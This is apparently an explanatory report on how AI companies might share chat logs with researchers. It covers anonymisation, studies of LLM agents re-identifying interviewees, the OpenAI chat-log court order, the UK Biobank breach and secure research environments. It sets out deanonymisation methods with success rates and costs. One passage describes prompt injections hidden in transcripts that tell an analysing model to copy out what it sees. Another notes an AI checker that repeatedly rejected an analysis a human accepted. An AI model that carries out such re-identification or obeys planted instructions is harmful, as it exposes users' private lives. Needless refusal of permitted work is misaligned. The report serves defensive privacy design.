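| Detect names and numbers | Software masks the three people, the island, the date and the phone number | The only vet on an island, a ferry accident, and a brother-in-law who was the skipper |
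| Generalise places and dates | The island becomes "a rural area" and Monday becomes "soon" | A news search for ferry accidents finds the skipper, and his family leads to her |
| Rewrite or summarise | "Someone who has slept badly since an accident involving a relative is taking a drug from work and asks about losing their licence" | Little for a stranger, but perhaps enough for a colleague who noticed missing stock |
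| Sample | The company keeps one chat in a thousand, and no more than one per user | The same details, though nobody can assume that she is in the data |
| Check by hand | A reviewer searches the web for the remaining details and drops the chat if they lead to anyone | Anything that only a local person would recognise |

The pipeline has to treat the chatbot's replies and any uploaded files the same way as the user's messages, because they repeat what the user said. It also has to protect Tom, who is easier to find than Ruth.

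Many published collections rely mainly on the second step. For *ShareChat*, for example, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users of five chatbots had shared through public links. They removed personal information with Presidio, Microsoft's free masking software, together with a name-recognition program and their own rules. The conversations are in 101 languages, but the paper lists only ten that the filter handled. Filters of this kind look for categories such as names, dates and card numbers, so they can miss an identifying description such as "the only vet".

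Rewriting a conversation as a summary protects Ruth much better but can ruin the research. A safety researcher may want to know whether the assistant notices a drug problem that a user mentions in passing, between a family crisis and a question about a licence. The summary states the drug problem plainly, so the researcher can no longer judge how easy it was to miss.

Checking by hand requires someone to read private chats, as OpenAI's contractors did in Project Lily, and nobody can read millions of them. If reviewers check a random 1,000 chats and find nothing identifying, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 chats in a release of a million.

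### How often attackers succeed

In August 2006, AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each username. Within days, New York Times reporters traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for local landscapers and people who shared her surname. AOL took the file down, but people had already copied it.

The reporters had to do this by hand, which protected most of the other users. AI agents have removed much of that protection. The best evidence comes from 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals about their use of AI. Anthropic published the interviews in December 2025 after removing some identifying details.

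In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the scientists in the 125 interviews. A model first picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for matching publications and gave each a confidence rating. Li checked the matches for the seven top-rated interviews by hand and accepted six. Some matches were to a thesis with one author, which identified the interviewee, while others only narrowed the search to a paper's coauthors. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

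Li notified Anthropic the day after the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to let the raw transcripts be published and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the AI interviewer had told participants in the general workforce group that their answers "won't be personally attributed to you", which they could reasonably have taken as a promise of anonymity.

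Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested an agent on 33 of the same scientists. The agent named 11 people and refused or gave no answer for the other 22. The researchers judged nine of the 11 names to be correct. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%.

The lower figure is probably a better guide to a mixed population, since scientists' published papers make them easier to identify. None of these figures transfers directly to chat logs. The interviewer asked people to describe their work, which many chatbot users never do, but users also tell chatbots things they would leave out of an interview. No participant has confirmed a match, so nobody knows how many matches were wrong or how many people a better attacker would have found.

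Wen and Li therefore built a test with known answers. They used public information about 822 people who had identified themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum, and had a model write an interview for each without direct identifiers. They then ran 15 attacker configurations. The best five named the right person in 47% to 48% of interviews. Three models whose weights anyone can download did so in 15% to 28% without searching the web, because their weights already contained enough information about the people. For six configurations, 89% to 97% of the names given with high confidence were correct, so a criminal could get a reliable list by discarding the less confident answers.

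These people had chosen to be visible online, so the figures are too high for the general public. The same is true of another test by Lermen and colleagues. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had public links to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had an agent try to identify the users. It identified 226 (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

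### How much the filters miss

A filter's miss rate normally means the share of names and numbers it overlooks. These misses do happen. ShareGPT, an open collection of ChatGPT conversations, was withdrawn because it contained social security numbers and other personal details, as Tran and colleagues recount. But a filter could catch every name and still leave Ruth exposed, so it is more useful to measure how many people an attacker can identify after filtering.

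In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 of Anthropic's real interviews that an agent had already traced to a person or a small group. They removed identifying details from each interview in several ways, then tried to re-identify the speakers with three models. They also measured how much useful detail survived by checking whether a reader could still connect facts about the speaker with what the speaker said.

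| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Research detail kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and numbers with Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, with brief instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Repeated rewriting against a simulated attacker | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, the team's own method | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
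| Random word replacement at its strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The ranges show results against the weakest and strongest attackers. AURA does better than the other rewriting methods because it starts with an agent that searches the web for whatever makes this speaker identifiable. It then masks those details, writes several replacements and picks the version that leaks least. For Ruth, it might flag the ferry accident, which a fixed list of personal details would leave out.

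Masking failed in half to three-quarters of these interviews. The team deliberately chose people whom an agent could find, so this isn't the failure rate for all users, but these are the people a filter exists to protect. AURA comes with no guarantee either, and the strongest attacker still identified six or seven of the 53.

Wen and Li got a similar result on 143 of their synthetic interviews, chosen from those that at least one attacker had solved. After masking, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the attackers' average success rate from 75.1% to 34.2%, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details are still a poor choice for research data because they corrupt the findings and could lead an attacker to an innocent person.

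### The order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT chats

The largest known disclosure of chat logs to outsiders resulted from a lawsuit. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to see whether ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. They originally sought 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI stores. OpenAI offered 20 million, which it said would take about 12 weeks to anonymise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025).

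The two sides then disagreed about whether the publishers could have the whole sample or only the relevant chats. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, as Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports.

OpenAI's process removed names, contact information and numeric identifiers. In its brief to the court, OpenAI (2025) said the process was not designed to remove details that are private but not identifying, such as a user's finances or immigration status. The plaintiffs and their experts could see what was left, under a protective order that restricts how they handle it. The restrictions include "attorneys' eyes only" limits, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million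 ChatGPT Logs*.

OpenAI argued that the users had no part in the case and no chance to object. It proposed searching the sample for the publishers' text and handing over only the matches. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations were relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 chats in the sample. For the rest, OpenAI suggested the parties use software-generated labels. It also complained that the court had protected the Times's chat logs from disclosure.

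Judge Wang found that the other chats mattered too, because they could support OpenAI's defence by showing what else people use ChatGPT for. Judge Stein agreed that the reduced sample, the de-identification and the protective order protected users, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticised OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all this data.

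Kriger has a point about retention, but OpenAI was right about what its filter fails to remove. Some coverage, including MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), called the chats "anonymized". The judges did not need to decide whether the chats met the European standard for anonymization. Based on the interviews, a sample of this size would almost certainly contain identifiable people. Most of the protection therefore comes from the court order, which lawyers have strong professional reasons to obey.

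A research scheme shouldn't treat the case as a precedent for sharing on this scale. The court was applying evidence rules, which require a company to disclose what is relevant and proportionate. An access committee would probably have tried the search first.

### Linking a user's sessions

Researchers who study harm that builds up over months need to know which chats came from the same person, and an attacker wants to know the same thing.

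In a hypothetical country with a million users, one in 1,000 is a vet, one in 500 lives in a particular town, and one in 100 has twins. A chat that reveals only the job leaves 1,000 candidates, one that reveals only the town leaves 2,000, and one that reveals only the twins leaves 10,000. If a code links all three chats to the same person, and the traits are unrelated, the expected number of people who fit is 0.02, so anyone who does fit is almost certainly the writer. The EDPB says more generally that the larger a record is, the more likely it is to be unique.

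Timestamps add to the risk of re-identification even without any text. Lermen and colleagues cite an earlier finding that four points of place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. Chat logs rarely record location so precisely, but a year of timestamps shows when someone sleeps, works and goes on holiday.

Leaving out the code doesn't fully solve the problem. In one test, Lermen and colleagues split a Reddit user's history into an earlier and a later part and had their system match the two. Across this and two other matching tasks, the system found up to 68% of the true matches with 90% precision, while the best older methods found almost none. An attacker with a large file of unlinked chats might therefore be able to relink some of them.

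Current privacy tests mostly avoid linked data. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that combining its studies is not an effective way to identify users, because each study draws its own random sample from its own period. Anthropic says it would revisit this judgement if it supported research that follows users over time.

A scheme can reduce the risk and still allow the research. It can give each user a new code for every study, so that two research teams can't combine their files, and replace dates with the number of days since the first session. It can also limit the data to the period the research question requires. For a study of dependence, researchers may need only the length of each session and a rating of how much the user relied on the chatbot. Software could produce those ratings inside a controlled environment, and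 people could check them by reading a small sample of the conversations.

### What to publish and what to keep under control

The evidence supports roughly this division:

| Data | Where it belongs | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counts by topic for large groups | Public, after a check for small groups | They contain no individual records |
| Heavily rewritten chats | Public only if they survive an attack test | Good rewriting stops most attacks, but not all |
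| Original chats whose authors agreed to publication | Public, after masking and removal of details about other people | The authors accepted the risk, if the notice explained it honestly |
| Other single chats with names masked | Controlled environment | Masking fails too often for the people most at risk |
| Linked histories, and chats by children or people in crisis | Controlled environment, with text hidden where ratings are enough | They are the easiest to identify or the most harmful to expose |
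| The key from codes to accounts | A separate custodian, never the researchers | Withdrawal requires the key, but analysis does not |

In a controlled environment the data usually remains personal data, so the company should tell users so and avoid the word "anonymous".

### Commissioning an attack before release

Anyone planning to publish records should first pay an outside team to try to identify people in them. The ICO lets organisations run this test themselves but notes that outsiders may know of sources and techniques that staff have overlooked.

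The commission should start with a written description of the attacker. Anthropic wrote one for the Imperial College London team that tested its research summaries, describing an attacker with full knowledge of the method, the most capable AI models and anything a member of the public could reasonably obtain. That is a good start, but for actual chats it leaves out people who already know private facts about the user, such as the estranged partner who knows about the ferry accident and the missing ketamine. A test of chats should include attackers who receive a page of such facts about their target.

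The two sides also need to agree on what counts as successful re-identification. Anthropic's definition includes learning something sensitive about a small, identifiable group, and narrowing down who might have written a chat to a few real people. How few depends on the topic, since narrowing it to twenty people is much worse for a chat about leaving a spouse than for one about swimming.

The team can't measure its success rate unless its guesses can be checked against people's real identities. The organiser could recruit a few hundred volunteers, put their real chats through the same pipeline and mix those chats into the data. If the team identifies none of 300 volunteers, the true rate for people like them is probably below 1%. The team should also attack the chats that look riskiest, such as those that mention rare jobs or events that made the news, because a random sample may contain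 very few of them.

The team should test with several models, because in the study by Li and colleagues the strongest attacking model identified about 50% more people after masking than the weakest did. Web searches send details from the chats to a search company, so the team could start with downloaded models that run offline and use searches only on the volunteers' chats.

Anthropic gave its testers two weeks and $1,000 in credits, with an offer of more. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, $1,000 would buy between 250 and 1,000 attempts. That is enough to test a set of summaries but very few for a million chats, which real attackers could work on for years.

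The organiser should decide in advance what result would stop the release. One confirmed identification of someone who did not agree to publication ought to be enough, at least until the organiser has fixed the cause and run the test again. The organiser should also report how many names were wrong, because a false match can harm someone who never used the chatbot.

The ICO recommends reassessing the risk of re-identification when new attacks appear, when other organisations publish related data, and before new recipients get access. If a reassessment finds too much risk, the data holder can still tighten the rules or end access for data in a controlled environment. It can't recall chats that have already been published, so the test before publication needs a wide margin for future attackers with better models.

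## Analysing records inside a controlled environment

Researchers who need to read chats with only the names masked will usually have to do it inside a trusted research environment. UK Biobank had built most of one by the time of the April 2026 breach, but did not check the results that researchers took out.

### The Five Safes

British data holders commonly plan such environments around the **Five Safes**, a framework that grew out of work at the Office for National Statistics in 2003. It poses five questions about any use of sensitive data. In its report on the breach, UK Biobank lists how it answered each one:

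| | Question | UK Biobank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data? | It approves only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will these researchers follow the rules? | Staff vet every researcher |
| Safe settings | Does the system prevent unauthorised use? | Institutions sign a contract with strict security requirements |
| Safe data | How easily could the records identify someone? | Researchers receive only de-identified data |
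| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anything about a person? | Staff review researchers' publications |

The answers on settings and outputs are weak. medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* compares them with the official definitions, which call for screened outputs and a secure system that prevents unauthorised use. A contract doesn't stop anyone from copying a file, and by the time a paper appears, the data has already left the biobank. UK Biobank says the platforms now used for this work did not exist when it opened in 2012.

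If one of the five safeguards is weak, the others have to compensate. Masking protects chat logs poorly, so they need an especially secure setting and strict output checks.

### A researcher's day

Suppose that one of the computer scientists on the invented drug-warning study starts work in such an environment.

1. **Login.** She signs in with her own account and a physical security key. The system confirms that her project is still current and that she has finished her training.
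2. **Workspace.** A desktop appears on her screen, but it runs on the environment's servers. It contains the 10,000 conversations that the committee approved. She can't open a web browser, print, or paste text into a program on her laptop.
3. **Code import.** She has written a script that finds users' objections to drug warnings. She uploads it through a gateway, where staff or software scan it for malicious code and for outside data that could help to identify users.
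4. **Analysis.** The script runs, and the pharmacologist reads a sample of the conversations to see how often it was wrong. The system records which conversations each of them opens.
5. **Export request.** She places a table of results in an outgoing folder, with a note on what each number means and how many users it covers.
6. **Output check.** A trained checker from outside the study approves the table, asks for changes or refuses it. The table reaches her laptop only after approval.

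The controlled environment makes it hard to take out thousands of records, but it doesn't prevent a researcher from photographing the screen or remembering a conversation she has read.

OpenSAFELY, a British platform for research on electronic health records, avoids that risk by sending the code to the data. Researchers develop their scripts on dummy records. After a review, the platform runs the scripts on the real records, which the researchers never see, and returns only checked tables and charts. Ito and colleagues point out that the dummy records aren't derived from real ones, so researchers can use them to test whether a script runs but not to learn what the real data looks like. Medical researchers can often manage with this because they already know roughly what to expect. But users of MORF, an education platform that also ran code on hidden records, struggled to plan analyses and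 fix errors in data they couldn't see.

The OpenSAFELY method suits a study of chat logs that counts refusals or measures how long people talk, but not the pharmacologist's, who has to read chats to judge whether a warning was correct. A scheme could therefore run most studies without showing researchers any records, and reserve the workspace where records are visible for small samples that a person has to read.

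### Checking what leaves

Most output rules can be checked with arithmetic. The invented table below counts messages about stress at work by the user's occupation. The checker requires at least ten users per cell. The fourth column is only for the checker and never leaves the environment.

| Occupation | Users | Messages | Messages from the most active user | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 212 | 1,480 | 61 | Release |
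| Nurses | 48 | 390 | 24 | Release |
| Farmers | 14 | 610 | 520 | Release the number of users, withhold the messages |
| Vets | 3 | 27 | 15 | Withhold the row |

The vets fall below the **minimum cell size** because there are only three of them. A colleague could guess who they are, and one of the three could work out a lot about the other two.

The total for farmers passes that test but fails on **dominance**, meaning one person accounts for most of a total. One farmer sent 85% of the messages, so anyone who knows a farmer who talks to a chatbot all day could estimate that person's use quite closely. The drug-warning study avoids this problem by taking only one conversation per user.

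If a table withholds the row for vets but gives a grand total of 277 users, a reader can subtract the other three rows and work out that there are three vets. UK Biobank tells researchers to calculate totals without the withheld numbers. It also recommends rounding counts to a base of at least five, and requires at least 100 participants per cell on websites that let visitors browse results.

**Subtraction between tables** is harder to catch because each table can be safe alone. Suppose the team reports that 19 of the 48 nurses mentioned self-harm, and later publishes a second table for England only, in which 18 of 47 nurses did. Every number is above ten, but subtracting one table from the other shows that the sample includes exactly one nurse outside England, who mentioned self-harm. Rounding to the nearest five would hide this by giving 20 of 50 in the first table and 20 of 45 in the second.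 The checker can only spot such a pair by keeping a record of everything the environment has released, including results from other teams.

### What happened at UK Biobank

On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned the biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer participants' records, and staff traced them to approved projects:

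| Approved project | What the listing offered | What UK Biobank learned |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya Hospital | Records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes | A postgraduate outside the project used a colleague's login |
| Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, with China-Japan Union Hospital | Code for extracting protein measurements, with a screenshot of coded identifiers | Unexplained, since a dataset obtained from the seller matched a different project, in Shanghai |
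| Tongji Hospital | Part of the records, with some health outcomes | A temporary employee used a registered researcher's login |

UK Biobank told the British government about the listings on 20 April, and Alibaba removed them with help from both governments. On 23 April the technology minister Ian Murray told the House of Commons that at least one dataset "appeared to contain data from all 500,000 UK Biobank volunteers", as DW reported. The data could include sex, age, month and year of birth, social and economic status, habits and measurements from samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026). It did not include names or addresses. UK Biobank's investigators describe tables of data, not the genomes that some coverage mentioned, and the platform had never let anyone download whole genome sequences.

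UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, but this is hard to verify because Xianyu doesn't carry files, so sellers have to deliver them by other means. A monitoring firm working for UK Biobank obtained five datasets connected to the listings. Four contained public statistics, but the fifth appeared to contain real participants' records.

UK Biobank closed its research platform to everyone on the day of Murray's statement. In *A message from Professor Sir Rory Collins*, Collins promised participants a strict limit on the size of exported files, daily monitoring of exports for suspicious behaviour, and an automated check by around the end of the year. UK Biobank expected to reopen the platform in early May. A size limit alone would have been a poor safeguard, because a file with the birth month and one diagnosis code of every participant is smaller than ten megabytes.

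### How the records got out

Since August 2024, the platform had blocked downloads of every file that UK Biobank supplied. Researchers could still download any file they had made themselves, because they needed their results for papers. UK Biobank's rules prohibited putting participants' records in those files, and its compulsory training covered the rules, but no person or program checked the files before download. Investigators believe that the people behind the listings altered the records and then exported them as results. This takes little skill, because deleting one column and saving the table under a new name creates a new file.

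The platform's operator checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank also had services searching the internet for exposed data, but none of them found the listings. An independent risk expert who advised the investigation thought that without the email, UK Biobank might never have known.

An airlock on the platform can't protect the many copies of the data that were already outside it. Between 2012 and 2024, UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data, and around 200 later received exemptions from the new rule. The project at Second Xiangya Hospital had a downloaded copy. Some projects may keep their copies until April 2027.

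Careless researchers had been exposing data for years. Journals often require authors to publish their code, and some uploaded participants' records along with it. UK Biobank confirmed in March 2026 that this had happened dozens of times, Digital Health reported, while medConfidential puts the number above 500. The Next Web's *UK Biobank’s 500,000 genomes were listed for sale on Alibaba* reports that UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to the code-sharing site GitHub in the second half of 2025. One exposed file contained hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. A Guardian reporter found one volunteer's records in the leaked data using the volunteer's month and year of birth and details of a major operation. UK Biobank says the volunteer cooperated and that it knows of no one identified against their will.

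### What investigators have found since

A committee of UK Biobank's board and outside advisers published its findings in June. Its account depends heavily on what the hospitals reported, and the committee doesn't know who, if anyone, the sellers were working for. At the time, it was still reviewing the platform's logs, which date back to mid-2024 and may be incomplete. A second anonymous tip had led to MUMDATA, a Chinese training company. Its course materials included a screenshot that staff traced to a project at Soochow University.

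medConfidential objects that the committee interviewed nine people in one day and left the earlier exposures out of its review, and that UK Biobank's own lawyer served as its secretary. These are fair criticisms of its independence, but the report is still damaging to UK Biobank, because it admits that the platform lacked an output check.

UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 17 April. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators opened a separate enquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had unlawfully obtained or disclosed personal data. The ICO does not appear to have published a ruling on either matter.

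The automated airlock is not due until 2027. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, told researchers to expect the platform to reopen gradually from September, with no downloads at first. Manual checks with "only limited capacity" would follow later in 2026 and automated checks by early 2027, although the investigators' detailed timetable has the automated part finished between April and June. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. Before the platform reopens, outside experts must vouch for its security, and the public bodies that supply health records must be satisfied with it.

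Researchers were still asking for news in mid-September. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an invitation to a session on 16 December, describes a staged reopening and says the session will explain what researchers can take off the platform. It does not state whether manual checking has begun.

### Rogue researchers or a bad design?

UK Biobank's head blamed the data incident on "a few bad apples", according to a headline carried by AllMind AI (*Biobank data incident caused by 'a few bad apples', boss says*). This explanation has some merit, since no environment can make everyone honest. Tens of thousands of researchers used the data, and very few are known to have offered it for sale. The sellers must have known they were breaking the rules, and at two hospitals they got in because they had access to a colleague's login.

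But UK Biobank knew about the gap. It had been working on a specification for an airlock since March 2025, and NHS England and the government had already required output checks before UK Biobank could share GP records through the platform. A month before the breach, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) warned that the platform seemed to lack output checking and that nobody independent had assessed it against the Five Safes. Even Murray, while defending the charity's response, told MPs that it had found "the loopholes that enabled the download", according to Parallel Parliament's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called the old arrangement a "structural vulnerability that was built on trust".

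The design deserves more of the blame. A data holder with 20,000 users should expect a few to be dishonest and many to be careless, and the same missing check let both take records out. Dishonesty also doesn't explain most of the files on GitHub, which researchers posted by accident. UK Biobank can reasonably say that an automated check at its scale would be the first of its kind. It could have introduced a slower manual check earlier. That would have delayed research, but after the breach UK Biobank had to stop the research altogether.

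### Adapting the environment to chat logs

UK Biobank's records are mostly numbers and codes, which are easier to check than conversations. A checker can count the users in each table cell and apply a minimum, but that test doesn't work for a paragraph. Even outputs that look like statistics can contain identifying text. If a researcher asks a language model to sort chats into topics and name them, it might call one "Grief after a ferry accident in the family", which would point to Ruth Penhallow, the invented island vet, even if the topic contained 50 chats. Someone should therefore read all text before it leaves the environment, including labels, chart captions and code comments.

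A size limit protects text even less than it protects health records, because one megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words of English, enough for several hundred short chats.

**Trained models.** A safety researcher may want to share a classifier trained on real chats to detect, for example, growing dependence on a chatbot. UK Biobank's investigators warn that people may be able to prompt a model trained on participants' records into reproducing them. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, carry a similar risk because software can sometimes reconstruct much of a short text from them. The checker can't detect either risk by looking at the numbers. The simplest rule is to treat models and embeddings as records and keep them inside the environment, where other approved teams can use them. A researcher who needs to publish a classifier could retrain it on synthetic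 or donated chats, then report how well it works on the real ones.

Some transcripts contain working instructions for making weapons or breaking into computers. Outputs from studies of these transcripts can be unsafe to release even if they protect every user's privacy, so they need a second checker with the relevant technical knowledge. The workspace could also hide such passages until a researcher gives a reason for opening them.

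Transcripts can also contain instructions aimed at an AI system, such as to ignore its task and copy out everything it can see. A language model analysing the chats may follow them. The environment should give that model no internet connection and access only to the chats it is currently rating, and should treat its output as unchecked text.

### Large computers inside the boundary

Researchers can't send chats out of the environment to an ordinary commercial AI service for analysis, so the model has to run inside it. A single server might handle 10,000 chats, but rating millions of them with a large model takes far more hardware than most research environments have.

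*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a research environment can borrow computing power from a supercomputer. The team installed a system called FRIDGE on Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer at Bristol. An existing research environment, called the "home" environment, sends a job to a sealed section of the supercomputer. The job runs there on machines with no direct connection to the public internet, and the home environment retrieves the results. The home environment's operator approves the software and controls the data and the users. Neither the supercomputer's staff nor its other customers can see inside the sealed section.

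This was harder than renting a cloud server. The machines in a supercomputer exchange data quickly over a special network that bypasses the operating system's usual controls, so standard software for keeping customers apart can't detect that traffic. The team had to modify the network software so that each job gets its own labelled channel, which the switches enforce. They regard the result as a baseline that still needs hardening before it can become a regular service.

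The same team set up isolated hosting for large language models, partly to meet demand from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. An environment for chat logs would need to combine the two, with the model running inside the sealed section next to the records. This would also be useful politically, because researchers would not have to run their analyses on the machines of the company they were studying. An independent intermediary could control the logs while a public supercomputer supplied the chips. Researchers would mostly have to use open-weight models, though, since a company is unlikely to install its best closed model on someone else's hardware.

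### ReLEAF: less vetting, more checking

Ito and colleagues think conventional environments focus too much on vetting researchers. Staff spend months deciding whether to trust a researcher, but nobody reliably detects misuse of the data once the researcher has access. The team's system, ReLEAF, lets known researchers start quickly and relies on software and output review to limit what they can learn.

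It works in two stages. Researchers first download synthetic data, which software generates from statistics on the real records after adding random noise to protect individuals. They explore this data to form hypotheses. If a finding looks worth publishing, they submit a research question and a short program. The data holder reviews the request, runs the program on the real records and checks the output before releasing it. The second stage is essential because, in the team's earlier work, only 36% of analyses on synthetic data gave the same result on the real data.

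The team tested ReLEAF on Japanese pupils' use of an e-book reader, with about 120 pupils in each year group:

| Trial | Users | Requests | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 graduate students | 38 | 4 |
| Second | 6 researchers | 40 | 11 |
| Third | 90 undergraduates | 203 | 13 |

The rules became more specific as the trials went on. By the third trial, users had to round their numbers and could not request individual values, a minimum or maximum, or a plot with one dot per person. A minimum is a risk because it reveals one pupil's actual score.

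One rejected request in the third trial shows how easily people miss a disclosure. The output grouped pupils by how regularly they used the e-book reader and hid the test scores of the smallest groups. But a preview on synthetic data also showed the size of each group, and one group contained a single pupil. On real data, that could have revealed that exactly one pupil hardly ever opened the book. The AI assistant that helped users prepare requests had approved this one. In the second trial, the assistant made the opposite mistake, repeatedly rejecting an analysis that the human expert then accepted. The assistant used GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken, but its errors are a warning for UK Biobank, which wants an AI-based engine to make most of its export decisions.

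The trials did not test ReLEAF against anyone trying to cheat. To save time, reviewers in the third trial did not read a program closely if its output made sense from the labels. Ito and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest user could get records out under false labels. This is close to what happened at UK Biobank, so a scheme that vets researchers less would have to examine their code more carefully.

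ReLEAF would work for part of a chat-log scheme, because synthetic tables of session lengths, topics and dependence ratings would let researchers write and debug code while they wait for approval. Synthetic conversations would be much less useful, for the same reason simulated users are a weak substitute for real ones. A study that depends on how people phrase things needs the visible workspace and a proper review.

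### Monitoring and sanctions

Caixin reported in November that UK Biobank now plans to monitor researchers more actively and penalise violations more heavily. It has added a second step to its login, but a researcher who shares a password with a colleague can usually share a code too. A security key tied to one person's computer is harder to share. For chat logs, the environment should also compare what each researcher opens with what the committee approved. If the pharmacologist starts searching for a politician's name, the system should lock her account immediately, before anyone investigates.

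People are still the best detectors of misuse. Both Chinese leads reached UK Biobank through anonymous emails from researchers, so any scheme should let people report misuse confidentially and protect those who do.

UK Biobank banned both the individuals and the hospitals linked to the three listings. Banning an institution punishes colleagues who did nothing wrong, but it gives every hospital and university a reason to police its own staff. A temporary suspension would suit cases where the facts are unclear better than a ban. Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital and China-Japan Union Hospital, for example, lost access although nobody has explained how their identifiers came to be in the listing, and UK Biobank says it may reconsider.

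*UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (2026), a *Nature* piece excerpted by the Open Access Tracking Project, argues for an international agreement that combines real-time auditing with legal accountability and proportionate sanctions. No such agreement exists, and a British regulator has little power over a temporary employee in China. Until that changes, an AI scheme could admit only institutions in countries where it can enforce its contracts. This would exclude some good researchers, though they could still send code for others to run.

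Penalties should also distinguish carelessness from theft. If a researcher accidentally publishes a few chats, the scheme's administrators might suspend their access until they have removed the chats and repeated the training. If someone lends a login, both people should lose access for a fixed period. A researcher who sells records should be permanently banned and reported to the police and their funder. If penalties for honest mistakes are too severe, researchers will hide them, and administrators will learn about leaks too late to contain them.

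### Telling users after a breach

UK Biobank reported the breach to the regulator within the legal limit of 72 hours. It had agreed with the government to tell participants at the same time as Parliament, on 23 April, but many heard from the news first. Emails went out between 28 April and 1 May, and the last letters followed on 7 May, more than three weeks after the tip-off. Investigators found that the timing angered participants more than anything else, and they recommended a system that can contact everyone on the same day.

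By 22 May, 158 of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing. The low number is reassuring for research, but it doesn't show that the rest were content.

An AI company could reach its users through the chatbot within hours. It should tell each user whether their conversations were in the stolen files, which the custodian of the account codes would have to look up. The notice should appear only after the user logs in, and any email should leave out the name of the study, because a message about research on domestic abuse could endanger someone if a partner saw it first.

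## Answering research questions without showing the conversations

A controlled environment stops records from leaving, but researchers inside it can still read them. Under **aggregate-only access**, researchers send questions to the data holder and receive only group-level answers. In 2026 three outside teams used this method to study how people use Claude. The teams saw no conversations, which removed the most obvious risk to users but also prevented the teams from checking whether Anthropic's software had analyzed the conversations correctly.

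### How Sentinel answers questions about drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built its Sentinel System after Congress told it in 2007 to more actively monitor medicines already on the market. Insurers and hospital groups keep their own records but convert them to a common format. To find out, for example, how often people who start a certain drug go to hospital with bleeding, Sentinel's coordinating centre sends the same program to each organisation. Each one runs the program on its own computers and returns mostly totals, which the centre combines.

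In 2012 the FDA used a pilot version to investigate reports of bleeding among patients on dabigatran, a blood thinner. New users bled no more often than new users of warfarin, an older drug. But the comparison made little allowance for differences between the two groups of patients, so the totals may have been accurate and still given a misleading answer. In 2014 a larger FDA study of Medicare patients found more bleeding in the stomach and gut with dabigatran, though less in the brain.

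Diagnosis codes can also be wrong, so Sentinel's partners can pull a sample of patients' charts and have clinicians check whether the patients had the condition. Chat logs have no such codes, so AI companies use a language model to read each conversation and decide what it is about before anyone can count the ones about medicines or suicide.

### How Anthropic Insights works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the system that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A study goes through six steps:

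1. **Sampling.** Staff draw a random sample of conversations from a fixed period.
2. **Questions.** Claude reads each conversation and answers a list of questions that the researchers wrote, such as "what task is the user working on?" Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. Ordinary software handles questions that need no judgement, such as the number of messages.
3. **Clustering.** For open-ended questions, software turns each answer into an embedding and groups answers with similar meanings. For multiple-choice questions, it simply counts the answers.
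4. **Minimum sizes.** The system drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts. It checks both because one heavy user could otherwise fill a cluster alone.
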